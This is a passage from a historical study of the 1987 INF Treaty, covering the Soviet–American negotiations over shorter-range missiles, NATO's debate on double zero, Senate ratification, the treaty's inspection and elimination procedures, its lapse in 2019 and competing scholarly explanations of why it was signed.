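Shultz arrived with an awkward demand for the right to build missiles with ranges between 500 and 1,000 km, up to whatever number the Soviet Union kept. The United States had none deployed, but NATO insisted on equal limits. Gorbachev replied that he was willing to get rid of all of his, and asked why the Americans should reserve the right to build some. Time's *Now Super Zero* described Gorbachev that month as "the man who keeps saying yes".

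Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev offered. The National Security Archive says that when he met Shultz on 14 April, he agreed for the first time to a global double zero, which would eliminate both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe. It says Shultz did not grasp this, probably because he had no instructions to pursue it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes a smaller offer, in which the Soviet side proposed to remove shorter-range missiles from Europe within a year and discuss the rest in separate talks. The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April supports the second account, since it still allowed 100 intermediate-range warheads in Asia and its text did not mention shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev may have been exploring an idea that his negotiators could not yet propose.

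Each side also blamed the other for the 100 warheads. American officials said they had again told their Soviet hosts that they preferred a global zero. On 16 April Shevardnadze told the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep the 100 and opposed a global zero. At the same session Gorbachev called his talk with Shultz "good but empty" and did not mention what he had conceded on shorter-range missiles. Reagan was more cheerful in public, saying in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the talks held promise for an INF agreement "in the not too distant future".

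### The Oka

The concession that Gorbachev kept from the Politburo concerned the SS-23, a new mobile ballistic missile that the Soviet army called the Oka. Its builders had tested it to 400 km. At that range it fell below the negotiators' 500 km floor, and the Soviet Union could have kept it.

Shultz insisted that the missile could fly farther than 500 km and had to be covered by the treaty, or the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. In 1989, Gorbachev told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that this argument had taken place at the same table where they were sitting and that the Soviet side had objected at first, according to a transcript held by the University of Maryland.

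Gorbachev and Shevardnadze got the concession past the military by leaving it out of the discussion. Marshal Akhromeyev normally attended any meeting on INF, but this time they called him in only after the discussion of shorter-range missiles had finished, and nobody told him what they had decided. The next day's press coverage gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat next to Gorbachev during the negotiations on these weapons, but Savranskaya and Blanton point out that the transcripts show he had not.

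The officers' case was weaker than it looked. On 16 October the Five, the committee that prepared arms control positions, considered whether to give the Americans "factual" information about the Oka's range. The accompanying papers gave the range as up to 600 km with a modification called the Oka-U, but advised against telling the Americans. They suggested continuing to classify the missile at 400 km and asking the United States to lower the treaty's minimum range to 400 km, which would have covered the planned replacement for Lance, an American battlefield missile. So Shultz's suspicion had some basis, although the papers do not show that the missiles already in service could fly 600 km.

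The treaty's lower range limit stayed at 500 km, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Oka missiles. Officers kept trying to reopen the question through the summer and autumn, and according to Akhromeyev, the leadership responded by threatening them with party discipline. The military gave in about a week before the Washington summit, and some of its officials never signed the internal agreement.

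Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, finds little support for the belief, still held by some Russian experts, that Gorbachev traded the Oka for the cancellation of the new Lance missile. When Gorbachev complained to Baker in 1989 that the Americans were still developing the new missile, Ridgway, who had been at the 1987 talks, explained that they had only agreed not to have a missile with a range above 500 km. The new Lance had a planned range of 450 km. President George Bush ended the programme in 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Chekov thinks the changes in Europe would have ended it even if the Soviet Union had kept the Oka.

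### NATO argues about zero

Gorbachev's offer on shorter-range missiles left NATO governments with two realistic choices. They could deploy new missiles to match the Soviet ones or accept that neither side would have any. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says the governments ruled out leaving the matter for later talks.

The case for matching rested on the old worry about decoupling. With the Pershings and cruise missiles gone, NATO would still have aircraft, artillery and battlefield missiles, but fewer ways of threatening the Soviet Union from Europe. Thatcher was the most doubtful of the allied leaders. Many of Kohl's Christian Democrats had a more specific fear, expressed in a Bonn saying of the time that the shorter the range, the deader the Germans. The remaining missiles would mostly have ranges below 500 km, so any that were fired would probably land in one of the two German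 states.

However, the Soviet Union had about 135 shorter-range missiles in Europe and the United States had none. The right to match them was of little use unless some government would accept new American missiles, and after the protests of the early 1980s few wanted to. Under double zero, the Soviet Union would have to destroy existing missiles, while the United States would give up a deployment that would probably never happen. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, pressed for accepting it. The National Security Archive describes Kohl as the leader most in favour, but that description fits Genscher better, since Kohl took until June to settle the argument inside his coalition.

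NATO's foreign ministers, meeting in Reykjavik on 12 June, endorsed the elimination of shorter-range missiles and called on the Soviet Union to give up its remaining SS-20s. American negotiators presented the shorter-range missile proposal in Geneva four days later. It required the INF treaty itself to eliminate these missiles globally, including both the SS-12 and the SS-23.

### Global double zero

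General Chervov, who had carried the abolition plan to Gorbachev in Crimea, had lunch with Maynard Glitman, the chief American INF negotiator, in Geneva on 17 June. Chervov said he would informally take a proposal back to Moscow. Under it, the Soviet Union would agree to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide if the United States destroyed its missiles instead of converting them.

Soviet officials worried about conversion because the Pentagon had proposed removing a stage from the Pershing II, which would shorten its range, and giving the modified missile to West Germany. The United States might also have converted its ground-launched cruise missiles for use at sea. Washington authorised Glitman to reply that it would consider giving up conversion if the Soviet side proposed a full double zero.

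Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that the Soviet Union would adopt the global version. He acknowledged that the cuts would be unequal but said they were worth making to clear Europe of nuclear weapons, and he also wanted a "third zero" for tactical weapons. He made the offer public on 22 July in an interview with *Merdeka*, an Indonesian newspaper. An Asian audience suited the offer because the concession concerned missiles in Asia. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reported that the offer appeared to remove a major roadblock in Geneva. According to Chekov, China had also been pressing both governments to make the treaty global because it did not want the Soviet Union to keep missiles in Asia.

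Giving up the last 100 warheads made the treaty easier to write. If each side had kept some missiles, it would have needed factories to maintain them and test flights to check that they worked, and inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. Because neither side would keep any, the negotiators could eventually ban production and flight tests.

### Kohl and the Pershing IA

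West Germany owned 72 Pershing IAs, older missiles with a range of about 740 km, and American troops controlled their nuclear warheads. The Soviet draft of 27 April included those warheads for the first time. Soviet officials had not mentioned them to Shultz two weeks earlier.

The United States refused to discuss West Germany's missiles. It had maintained since 1979 that a treaty between two countries could not cover the weapons of a third, and a concession might have reopened the question of British and French forces. But the Soviet objection was reasonable. Under a double zero, West Germany would have kept ballistic missiles carrying American warheads in a range where the Soviet Union had none, and the Pentagon's conversion scheme suggested that West Germany might get newer ones.

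On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would not modernise its Pershing IAs and would dismantle them once the two powers had fully carried out a treaty based on double zero. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had privately appealed to Kohl. The arrangement let the United States say that it had never bargained over an ally's missiles, while the Soviet Union could expect them to be dismantled.

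Soviet officials still wanted a written commitment about the warheads. In September the two governments agreed that, once West Germany had ended its arrangement with the United States, the Americans would take back the re-entry vehicles, the nose sections that hold the warheads, and eliminate them by the same procedures as their own. Some disagreement remained, and a record published by the Office of the Historian shows Shultz handing Shevardnadze another draft on the Pershing IA in response to Soviet alternatives. The two sides finally agreed to eliminate the re-entry vehicles in the last 15 days of the treaty's three-year period, after the American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had been eliminated.

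The two sides had also disagreed about the timetable for destroying those missiles. American negotiators wanted the Soviet Union to come down to the American level before the United States destroyed anything. Soviet negotiators wanted both sides to cut by equal percentages over five years, which would have preserved the Soviet lead until near the end. They settled on three years, with both sides starting at once and reaching equal levels after 29 months. Both sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months.

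### The summit date and strategic arms

By late October the INF Treaty was nearly finished, and Gorbachev tried once more to get something in return for it. Shultz came to Moscow on 22 October expecting to set a date for the summit. Gorbachev wanted him first to agree on "key provisions" for a strategic arms treaty, which Gorbachev and Reagan could approve in Washington. He offered to accept fewer heavy missiles and to be more flexible about limits on particular kinds of weapon. Shultz preferred to leave the provisions to the negotiators, and Gorbachev called his position "foggy".

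Shultz left without a summit date. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ Sticking Point Delays U.S.-Soviet Summit* reported that he said Gorbachev had made new demands about SDI, while Shevardnadze said the main INF questions were resolved in principle. An American diplomat quoted in another Los Angeles Times article, *Summit Hitch May Not Hurt Strategic Pact Drive, U.S. Aide Says*, thought Gorbachev was mistaken if he expected the United States to change its position to get him to come. Gorbachev evidently reached the same conclusion, and on 28 October he wrote to Reagan proposing to visit in the first ten days of December.

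The package had come back for less than a week in a weaker form, which tied the summit instead of the treaty to SDI. By then Gorbachev had more to lose from delay than Reagan did. If the talks had collapsed, he would have lost the treaty and any hope of the strategic arms agreement he wanted to sign when Reagan visited Moscow in 1988.

Gorbachev did not get that agreement. In his letter, he said the remaining obstacle was how long both sides would be barred from withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. He wanted ten years, which Reagan had accepted at Reykjavik, but the United States had since reduced its offer to seven. Reagan's instructions for the summit also called for the Soviets to explicitly approve SDI tests in space and deployment after the period ended, both of which Gorbachev had repeatedly refused. Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Weinberger as defense secretary, told Akhromeyev in Washington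 that Congress would reject any strategic arms treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI.

The summit still produced some progress. The two sides agreed on a limit for ballistic missile warheads and promised to find a limit for nuclear cruise missiles at sea. On missile defences, they agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" for an unspecified period, which left each side free to keep its own interpretation of the treaty. Akhromeyev also wanted a joint commitment to halve the combined lifting power of each side's strategic missiles, but Nitze would let him record it only as a unilateral Soviet statement.

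Chernyaev, Gorbachev's adviser, thought this progress had kept the summit from being about INF alone. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 17 December that the meeting had been "bigger than Geneva or Reykjavik". Yakovlev had recommended a separate INF treaty largely to get a START treaty while Reagan was president, but Reagan left office without signing one.

### What the treaty eliminated

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in the East Room of the White House on 8 December 1987, at a time that Nancy Reagan's astrologer had chosen. By the middle of 1991 they and their successors had destroyed the following missiles, according to the National Security Archive:

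| Class | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889, mostly SS-20s | 677 Pershing IIs and cruise missiles |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 SS-12s and SS-23s | 169 Pershing IAs, all in storage |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The 169 American Pershings do not include the West German ones. The treaty required both sides to destroy missiles and launchers, but each could first remove and keep the nuclear devices and guidance systems. The missiles accounted for only about 5% of the two countries' nuclear warheads.

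Part of the imbalance came from the Soviet habit of keeping large reserves. Nearly 1,200 of the Soviet missiles were not deployed, according to Chekov's figures. Destroying those reduced immediate firepower less than one would expect from the totals, though stored missiles could still have been useful in a long war.

The main military reason for accepting the imbalance was a long-standing fear of the Pershing II. Soviet commanders believed the missile could fly 2,500 km, about 700 km farther than it really could. Chekov notes that nine of its 18 test launches had technical problems. Many officers supported the treaty because it removed every Pershing II.

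For Gorbachev the political reasons probably mattered more. His remark about Britain and France shows that he no longer judged the balance in Europe by counting missiles on each side. He saw the treaty as a first step towards much larger cuts and a different relationship with the United States, so he could accept an unequal bargain over one class of weapon to get started. Money mattered little; a general at the Soviet ratification hearing put the savings at just over $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*.

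The treaty's Soviet and later Russian critics objected to its scope as well as to the loss of the Oka. It covered only ground-launched missiles, in which the Soviet Union was ahead, and left out sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was ahead. In January 1991 the United States had 350 sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles and the Soviet Union had 146. Akhromeyev feared that NATO would add sea- and air-launched missiles to make up for those it lost under the treaty. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear Forces*, he said that any such increase would be "impermissible" and could endanger further agreements. He nevertheless endorsed the treaty at the hearing.

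### The Senate

The treaty's best-known critics in Washington were Republicans. Richard Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, complained that it took American nuclear missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks. They did not know how far Gorbachev was prepared to go in cutting conventional forces. He had raised the issue at the summit, where Reagan was not ready to discuss it, and a year later he announced large unilateral cuts. Senator Jesse Helms attacked the treaty because it let the Soviet Union keep its warheads.

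Public opinion was on Reagan's side. In a Washington Post poll published a week after the signing, his approval was 58%, up from 50%, and 65% of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev.

The longest argument in the Senate was partly about how treaties could be interpreted. Since 1985 the administration had claimed that the ABM Treaty permitted more than the Senate had understood when it approved it. Democrats feared that a president might reinterpret the INF Treaty in the same way, so they attached a condition requiring the United States to follow the meaning that the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval. No president could adopt a different one without the Senate's agreement. The Senate's leaders also delayed the debate in May until negotiators had settled some late disputes over inspection.

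The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, when Reagan was already on his way to Moscow. He and Gorbachev brought it into force there on 1 June.

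## The treaty's inspection rules and who conceded what

On 1 July 1988, a month after the INF Treaty came into force, 72 Soviet inspectors landed at an air force base in California. Fifty were there to count missiles and 22 to monitor the gate of a rocket factory in Utah, according to Wolfgang Richter's chapter in the volume by Gassert and colleagues. The Reagan administration had originally asked for much wider access on both sides than this. It gave up part of that demand in the summer of 1987, when its agencies began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States.

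### The American proposal

American negotiators presented their verification proposals on 12 March 1987, eight days after their draft treaty. They needed the extra time to consult West Germany and the other allies whose bases would have to admit Soviet inspectors. The most intrusive proposal would have let inspectors visit any suspect site at short notice, with the host unable to refuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an official acknowledged that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see the CIA's headquarters, and said the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. He thought the Soviets had more to lose from such an exchange, so he expected restraint from both sides.

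The package also included about 200 resident monitors on each side, at six to 14 facilities, and a full exchange of data on the missiles. The Soviet Union would have to stop encoding telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios back during a test flight. American officials said the Soviets encoded more than 90% of this data.

Few of them expected the Soviet government to accept everything, and some may not have wanted it to. Time reported that some hard-liners saw the demand to inspect suspect sites as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement. Defense Secretary Weinberger doubted that on-site inspection could work. In an undated memorandum in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, he wrote that if the two countries trusted each other enough for it to be effective, they probably would not need a treaty.

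### How much the Soviets accepted

The National Security Archive says the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the "any time and place" proposal, and that when Gorbachev met Shultz on 14 April, he offered a more thorough system than the United States was prepared for. The negotiating record suggests that the Soviets accepted the proposal less fully. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, their draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures in some form, but left out inspections of suspect sites and checks on the initial data.

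In other ways the Soviet draft went further, since it would have opened privately owned factories and American bases in third countries. By June the Americans wanted to inspect any facility owned or operated by either government, on its own territory or in the countries hosting its missiles, if banned missiles might be there, while the Soviets wanted to visit American military bases anywhere in the world and any site in the European deployment areas, whoever owned it. The American wording favoured the United States, because the Soviet state owned nearly every Soviet factory while private companies made many American weapons.

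Soviet negotiators said in public that their proposal was stricter than the American one, but in Geneva they could not explain important parts of it. They began to supply details between 16 June and 2 July. In August, Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspections of missile sites and factories. The agency's history gives no date on which the Soviets accepted the March proposal as a whole, but by August the Americans had good reason to think they might.

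### The American retreat

On 8 July Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned the White House chief of staff, Howard Baker, that senators would look hard at verification. He wrote that inadequate provisions would be difficult to sell however well the administration campaigned for them. In the last week of August, American negotiators relaxed their demand for inspections at suspect sites. On 14 September they presented a revised draft treaty with simpler verification rules and a protocol on how inspections would work. Reagan still called these rules the most stringent verification system of any arms control agreement in history.

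Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original demand because they feared the Soviets would agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviets walking around a missile plant owned by the American contractor Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall". Carlucci acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying some allies.

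The administration said publicly that Gorbachev's acceptance of global double zero in July had made such inspections unnecessary, because with no missiles left on either side, there would be no missile factories or working launch sites to inspect. This was only partly convincing. A total ban does make declared sites easier to check, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably hide its missiles at undeclared sites, which the ban did not make any easier to search.

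The fear of exposing American secrets explains the retreat better, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency nearly said so in its paper for the Senate. According to the paper, after July the government weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against the drawbacks of admitting Soviet inspectors to sensitive facilities and private property. It decided that something less than "anywhere, anytime" would serve American interests better.

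Conservatives were angry. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the new proposals did not guarantee against Soviet cheating. Some supporters of arms control were also disappointed, because they had hoped for a precedent for later treaties. On 18 November Perle, by then out of government, called the White House to say he might not be able to support the treaty. He blamed an "almost frantic negotiating climate" for concessions on verification. Baker's aide Rhett Dawson thought Perle was mainly trying to save a colleague's nomination to a Pentagon post, but advised Baker not to dismiss Perle's concerns.

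On the other rules, the Americans got most of what they wanted:

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect sites | Any site on demand, until August 1987 | Omitted in April; later, American bases worldwide | Declared sites only |
| Time between naming a site and arriving | A few hours | Enough to arrange transport and prepare the site | Up to nine hours |
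| What inspectors may examine | Anything large enough to hide a missile | The missiles their hosts show them | Anything large enough to hide a missile |
| Limits on the number of inspections | None for initial checks or for destruction | One quota for all inspections of declared sites | A quota for short-notice inspections only |
| Watching factory gates | Proposed in March, thought unnecessary by late summer | Proposed in October | One factory in each country |
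| Destroying missiles by launching them | Not allowed | Allowed for many missiles | Up to 100, in the first six months |

The Americans opposed destroying missiles by launching them because the flight data could help the Soviet Union keep a secret stock of missiles working. The compromise allowed the launches but banned telemetry, except for unencoded signals needed for safety.

The biggest Soviet concession was agreeing that inspectors could arrive within hours and look for items their hosts had not shown them. Soviet negotiators had first assumed that inspectors would come after ample preparation and count what was presented to them.

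### From declaration to inspection

The two governments attached a memorandum on data and two protocols to the treaty, one on destroying missiles and one on inspections. All of them appear in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987).

The two governments exchanged data first, so that inspectors would have something to check. Each declared how many missiles and launchers it had on 1 November 1987 and where it kept them, and supplied technical details, photographs and site diagrams. The Soviet side handed over its figures in four instalments, the last on 2 December, six days before the signing. Perle had complained about the lack of detailed figures when only part of the data had arrived.

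Both governments had to update the data a month after the treaty came into force and every six months after that. They also had to give 30 days' notice before starting to destroy missiles, and to report any movement of a missile between sites within 48 hours after it ended. They sent these messages through the new nuclear risk reduction centres, which they had agreed to study at Geneva in 1985.

There were five kinds of inspection:

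| Inspection | Period | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | That missiles and equipment at each site matched the declared figures |
| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles, launchers or equipment | That crews followed the agreed methods |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | That the missiles had gone and related work had stopped |
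| Short-notice | 30 August 1988 to 31 May 2001 | That the figures were still right, or that a closed site had stayed closed |
| Continuous monitoring | From July 1988, for up to 13 years | That no banned missile left a particular factory |

Only short-notice inspections had a yearly quota. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Missile factories were exempt from baseline, close-out and short-notice inspections.

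For a short-notice inspection in the Soviet Union, the American government announced a team's arrival at least 16 hours ahead without naming the site to be inspected. The team flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia and named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The Soviets then had one hour to stop missiles, launchers and related equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team to it.

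Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the site, or 32 if the hosts agreed. Unlike inspectors under the Stockholm accord, they could look inside buildings and vehicles if these were large enough to hold a banned item. They could measure and weigh objects, but only their hosts could take photographs. The hosts used the inspectors' instant camera and made a copy for each side. At the end, both teams tried to clear up anything ambiguous and recorded what they could not resolve. The inspectors' report had to be factual, since only their government could decide whether the other side had broken the treaty.

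The United States also had missile bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, although the Dutch base had not yet received any missiles. None of these countries had signed the treaty, so the United States made a separate agreement with all five in December 1987 that let Soviet inspectors enter. The Soviet Union needed similar consent from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

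### How an SS-20 disappeared

Before the treaty, the American government could only estimate how many SS-20s existed. In March 1987 the Los Angeles Times noted that the United States had never seen one. In the treaty's data exchange, the Soviet Union declared its SS-20s, and the updated declaration listed 654 of them by site.

The inspection of an SS-20 at a base in the western Soviet Union might have gone as follows. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors visited the base and counted the missiles and launchers to check them against the Soviet declaration. Other inspectors measured and weighed each type of missile at the sites where the Soviet Union would destroy them, and later teams used those figures to identify what they found.

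Before destroying the missile, the Soviet government gave notice and withdrew the whole regiment from the base. Moving complete units made them easier for inspectors to track. Soviet crews removed the nuclear devices and guidance equipment, and had 25 days to get the missile to the elimination site.

Soviet crews blew up the first SS-20s at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, while American inspectors watched. Roland Lajoie headed the On-Site Inspection Agency, which Reagan had set up in January 1988 to carry out the American side of the inspections. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalled leading the team that watched the first Soviet missile destroyed there, and said his inspectors had complete access during their preliminary inspection.

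By Richter's count, the Soviet Union destroyed 582 SS-20s with explosives at Kapustin Yar and Sarny. In the autumn of 1988 it launched the other 72 without warheads from two bases in Siberia. It destroyed the last SS-20 on 12 May 1991. American inspectors then confirmed that its base had closed, and they could return at short notice for another ten years.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Destroying every declared SS-20 would have achieved little if the Soviet Union had secretly built more. The plant that had assembled the SS-20, in the closed city of Votkinsk, was still assembling the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, explains that the two missiles looked alike.

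The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway cars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, only 20 cm shorter than that of the SS-25. Satellite photographs of a railway car leaving Votkinsk could not show which missile was inside.

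The Americans had wanted to monitor factories when they expected each side to keep 100 warheads. Once both sides had agreed to ban production, monitoring no longer seemed essential. Then, in October 1987, Soviet negotiators said that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable", and an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. This meant the plant might use SS-25 stages to build SS-20s. The Soviets themselves proposed that Americans monitor the plant's gate.

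Twenty-four American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. The treaty allowed 30. They could patrol the plant's perimeter and watch its exits around the clock, but they could not go inside. Anything large enough to hold an intermediate-range missile had to leave through a single gate with one road and one railway line. The inspectors could weigh and measure these loads and X-ray every missile canister. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and examine the missile.

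The eight openings alone would have been a limited check. If, for example, the plant had shipped 80 canisters in a year and one had held an SS-20, opening eight at random would have given the inspectors a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about two in three, so a Soviet government trying to rebuild its force would have run a large risk of being caught. The X-ray machine was meant to catch even a single missile.

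The Soviet Union could also have hidden SS-20s among the SS-25s at their bases. To guard against this, the treaty let the United States ask up to six times a year to view an SS-25 base from space. Within six hours, the Soviet side had to open the sliding roofs of the garages, bring out the missiles on their launchers and leave them in view. This right lasted for three years, or until a strategic arms treaty replaced it. From the end of 1989, inspectors could also use radiation detectors to tell the missiles apart, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

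The United States had no comparable problem with its own missiles. But it offered the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, so that both countries would have foreign inspectors at a factory gate. Soviet inspectors there could stop and measure any vehicle above a certain size. They had less to discover than the Americans at Votkinsk, but the arrangement helped Soviet officials present the monitoring as equal.

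### The inspections in practice

In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 129 inspections and Soviet teams about 31, because the Soviet Union had declared about 130 sites and the United States 31. The inspectors generally found what they had been told to expect. The declared totals had changed slightly since November 1987, from 1,836 to 1,846 missiles on the Soviet side and from 859 to 846 on the American side.

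By the end of May 1991, the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets 230. Besides the missiles, the two countries had destroyed 1,114 launchers and 7,771 other pieces of equipment. The American inspection agency had a budget of $120 million a year, more than a Soviet general expected his country to save in total through the treaty.

The most serious dispute in Richter's account concerned the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The Americans took more than a year to install it, and until then they had to rely on looking, measuring and opening canisters. Soviet officials worried about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and what the Americans would do with the magnetic tapes that stored the images. Early in March 1990, the plant sent out three railway cars carrying missile stages, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan them because the two sides had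 not yet agreed that the machine was ready. (Richter dates this to 1989, but he also places it after an agreement signed in December of that year.)

James Baker, the new secretary of state, complained to Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days of meetings they agreed on procedures that met the Soviet concerns and let the Americans use the machine without changing the treaty. The episode lasted nine days, and Richter reports no further problems at the gate.

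The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission to settle such questions. Officials from both countries met in Geneva whenever either side asked. In December 1989 the commission completed an agreement listing the cameras, sensors and other instruments that inspectors could use. This detail mattered because a host could delay an inspection by objecting to a piece of equipment.

### Why the task was manageable

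Long-range missiles are hard to hide completely because they need special launchers, trained crews and bases. Inspectors could skip any container or space too small to hold one. The plants that made the missiles were large, specialised and few, so a small team at one gate could watch a significant part of Soviet missile production.

The negotiators avoided counting nuclear warheads, which are much smaller than the missiles that carry them. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States was concerned that the destruction of warheads would be difficult to verify. The treaty therefore made the missiles unusable and left the nuclear material alone. This was enough to eliminate a class of weapon, but it did not show how the two countries might verify the abolition of nuclear weapons, which Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed at Reykjavik.

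The total ban did the most to make inspection easier. The Reykjavik terms would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, so an inspector who found one there would have had to know whether it was among the 33. Under the treaty, finding a single working SS-20 anywhere after the elimination period ended in 1991 was enough to show a violation.

The ban also made hidden missiles less useful. Because all missiles of this kind were banned, neither side could test-fire them openly or train crews to use them, and over time its commanders would have become less confident that any secret missiles would work. Even one test flight would have been a violation that the other side's sensors might detect. Inspections could still miss hidden missiles, because inspectors could visit only the sites that the other government had declared. The United States still depended on satellites and other intelligence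 to find anything elsewhere.

Inspectors also had no right to inspect the missiles of the two powers' allies. These included West Germany's Pershing IAs and the SS-23s owned by East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Bulgaria did not destroy the last of its SS-23s until October 2002.

### The end of inspections and of the treaty

The treaty had no expiry date, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. The negotiators had planned thirteen years of checks on the destruction of existing missiles and the closure of their bases, but had not created a permanent system for investigating new ones.

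In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. It repeated the charge in each of the next three years, according to Russia Matters, a website about US–Russian relations, and later said that Russia had deployed the missile. Its Russian name is 9M729, and American officials called it the SSC-8. In 2017 the New York Times described it as a ground-launched version of the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russian ships carried. The treaty's ban on long-range cruise missiles applied only to those launched from the ground.

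Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 its defence ministry displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km, just below the treaty's lower limit. American officials correctly replied that a display could not show how far the missile could fly, but they kept most of their own intelligence secret, so outsiders had to decide which government to trust. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the allies considered a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment".

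Russia countered that the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and that armed drones and the target missiles used in American defence tests also violated the treaty. The United States rejected all three claims.

The old inspections probably would not have settled the matter even if they had continued. They covered the sites listed in 1987 and 1988, and Russia could have kept a new missile somewhere else. Inspectors could have identified an SS-20 by measuring it, since both sides had declared its size and range. They could not have established a new cruise missile's range that way, because range depends on things that are not visible from outside, such as how much fuel the missile carries. A settlement would have needed new rules, and the two governments never agreed on any.

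President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Both countries suspended their participation in February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The United States officially cited the alleged violation, but that was probably not its only reason. Gassert and colleagues note that Russia and the United States had come to feel constrained by the treaty as China and North Korea, which it did not bind, built intermediate-range missiles.

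## Competing explanations of the INF Treaty

Scholars agree on most of what happened between 1985 and 1987 but not on why. A good explanation has to account for why the treaty came in 1987. The talks collapsed in 1983 with Reagan's zero option on offer, and four years later Gorbachev accepted a more sweeping version of it. By the end of 1991, the two countries had signed START and the Soviet Union had dissolved. A cause that was already strong in 1983, or became strongest only around 1991, cannot explain the timing by itself.

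### Soviet economic decline

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) argues that economic pressure drove the Soviet retreat from confrontation. The closed Soviet economy was falling behind, and Western companies were widening the gap by spreading production across borders. Competing with the West was becoming more expensive and joining its economy more attractive. Brooks and Wohlforth think Gorbachev's new ideas about security were largely a product of this pressure.

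One way to separate the influence of economic pressure from that of new ideas is to look at Soviet hard-liners, who felt the pressure but resisted the ideas. If even these "old thinkers" wanted to retreat, the economy probably mattered more. Marshal Akhromeyev complicates this test. He drafted the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, but he opposed both on-site inspection at Stockholm and giving up the Oka missile. Economic pressure may have persuaded men like him that the arms race had to slow down, but it did not persuade them to accept the concessions that produced the INF Treaty.

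The timing is also a problem. Wohlforth suggested that new ideas about policy began to reach the top leadership in 1982 and 1983, but in November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg 2014) recounts a similar objection from the historian Mark Kramer. Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 are full of anxious remarks about Soviet power, yet in Kramer's view none of the three leaders before Gorbachev would have considered the liberalising steps he took. Wohlforth replied in *Ideology and the Cold War* that Kramer's contrast between ideology and power was too rough. He and Brooks also pointed to earlier signs of retreat, including a cap on the growth of military spending before 1985.

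Trachtenberg thinks they should have gone further. He argues that Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s, and that it had probably been moderating their policy for years. His best evidence is a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981 about Poland, where the opposition movement Solidarity was threatening Communist rule. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took over. He was worried about Western economic sanctions.

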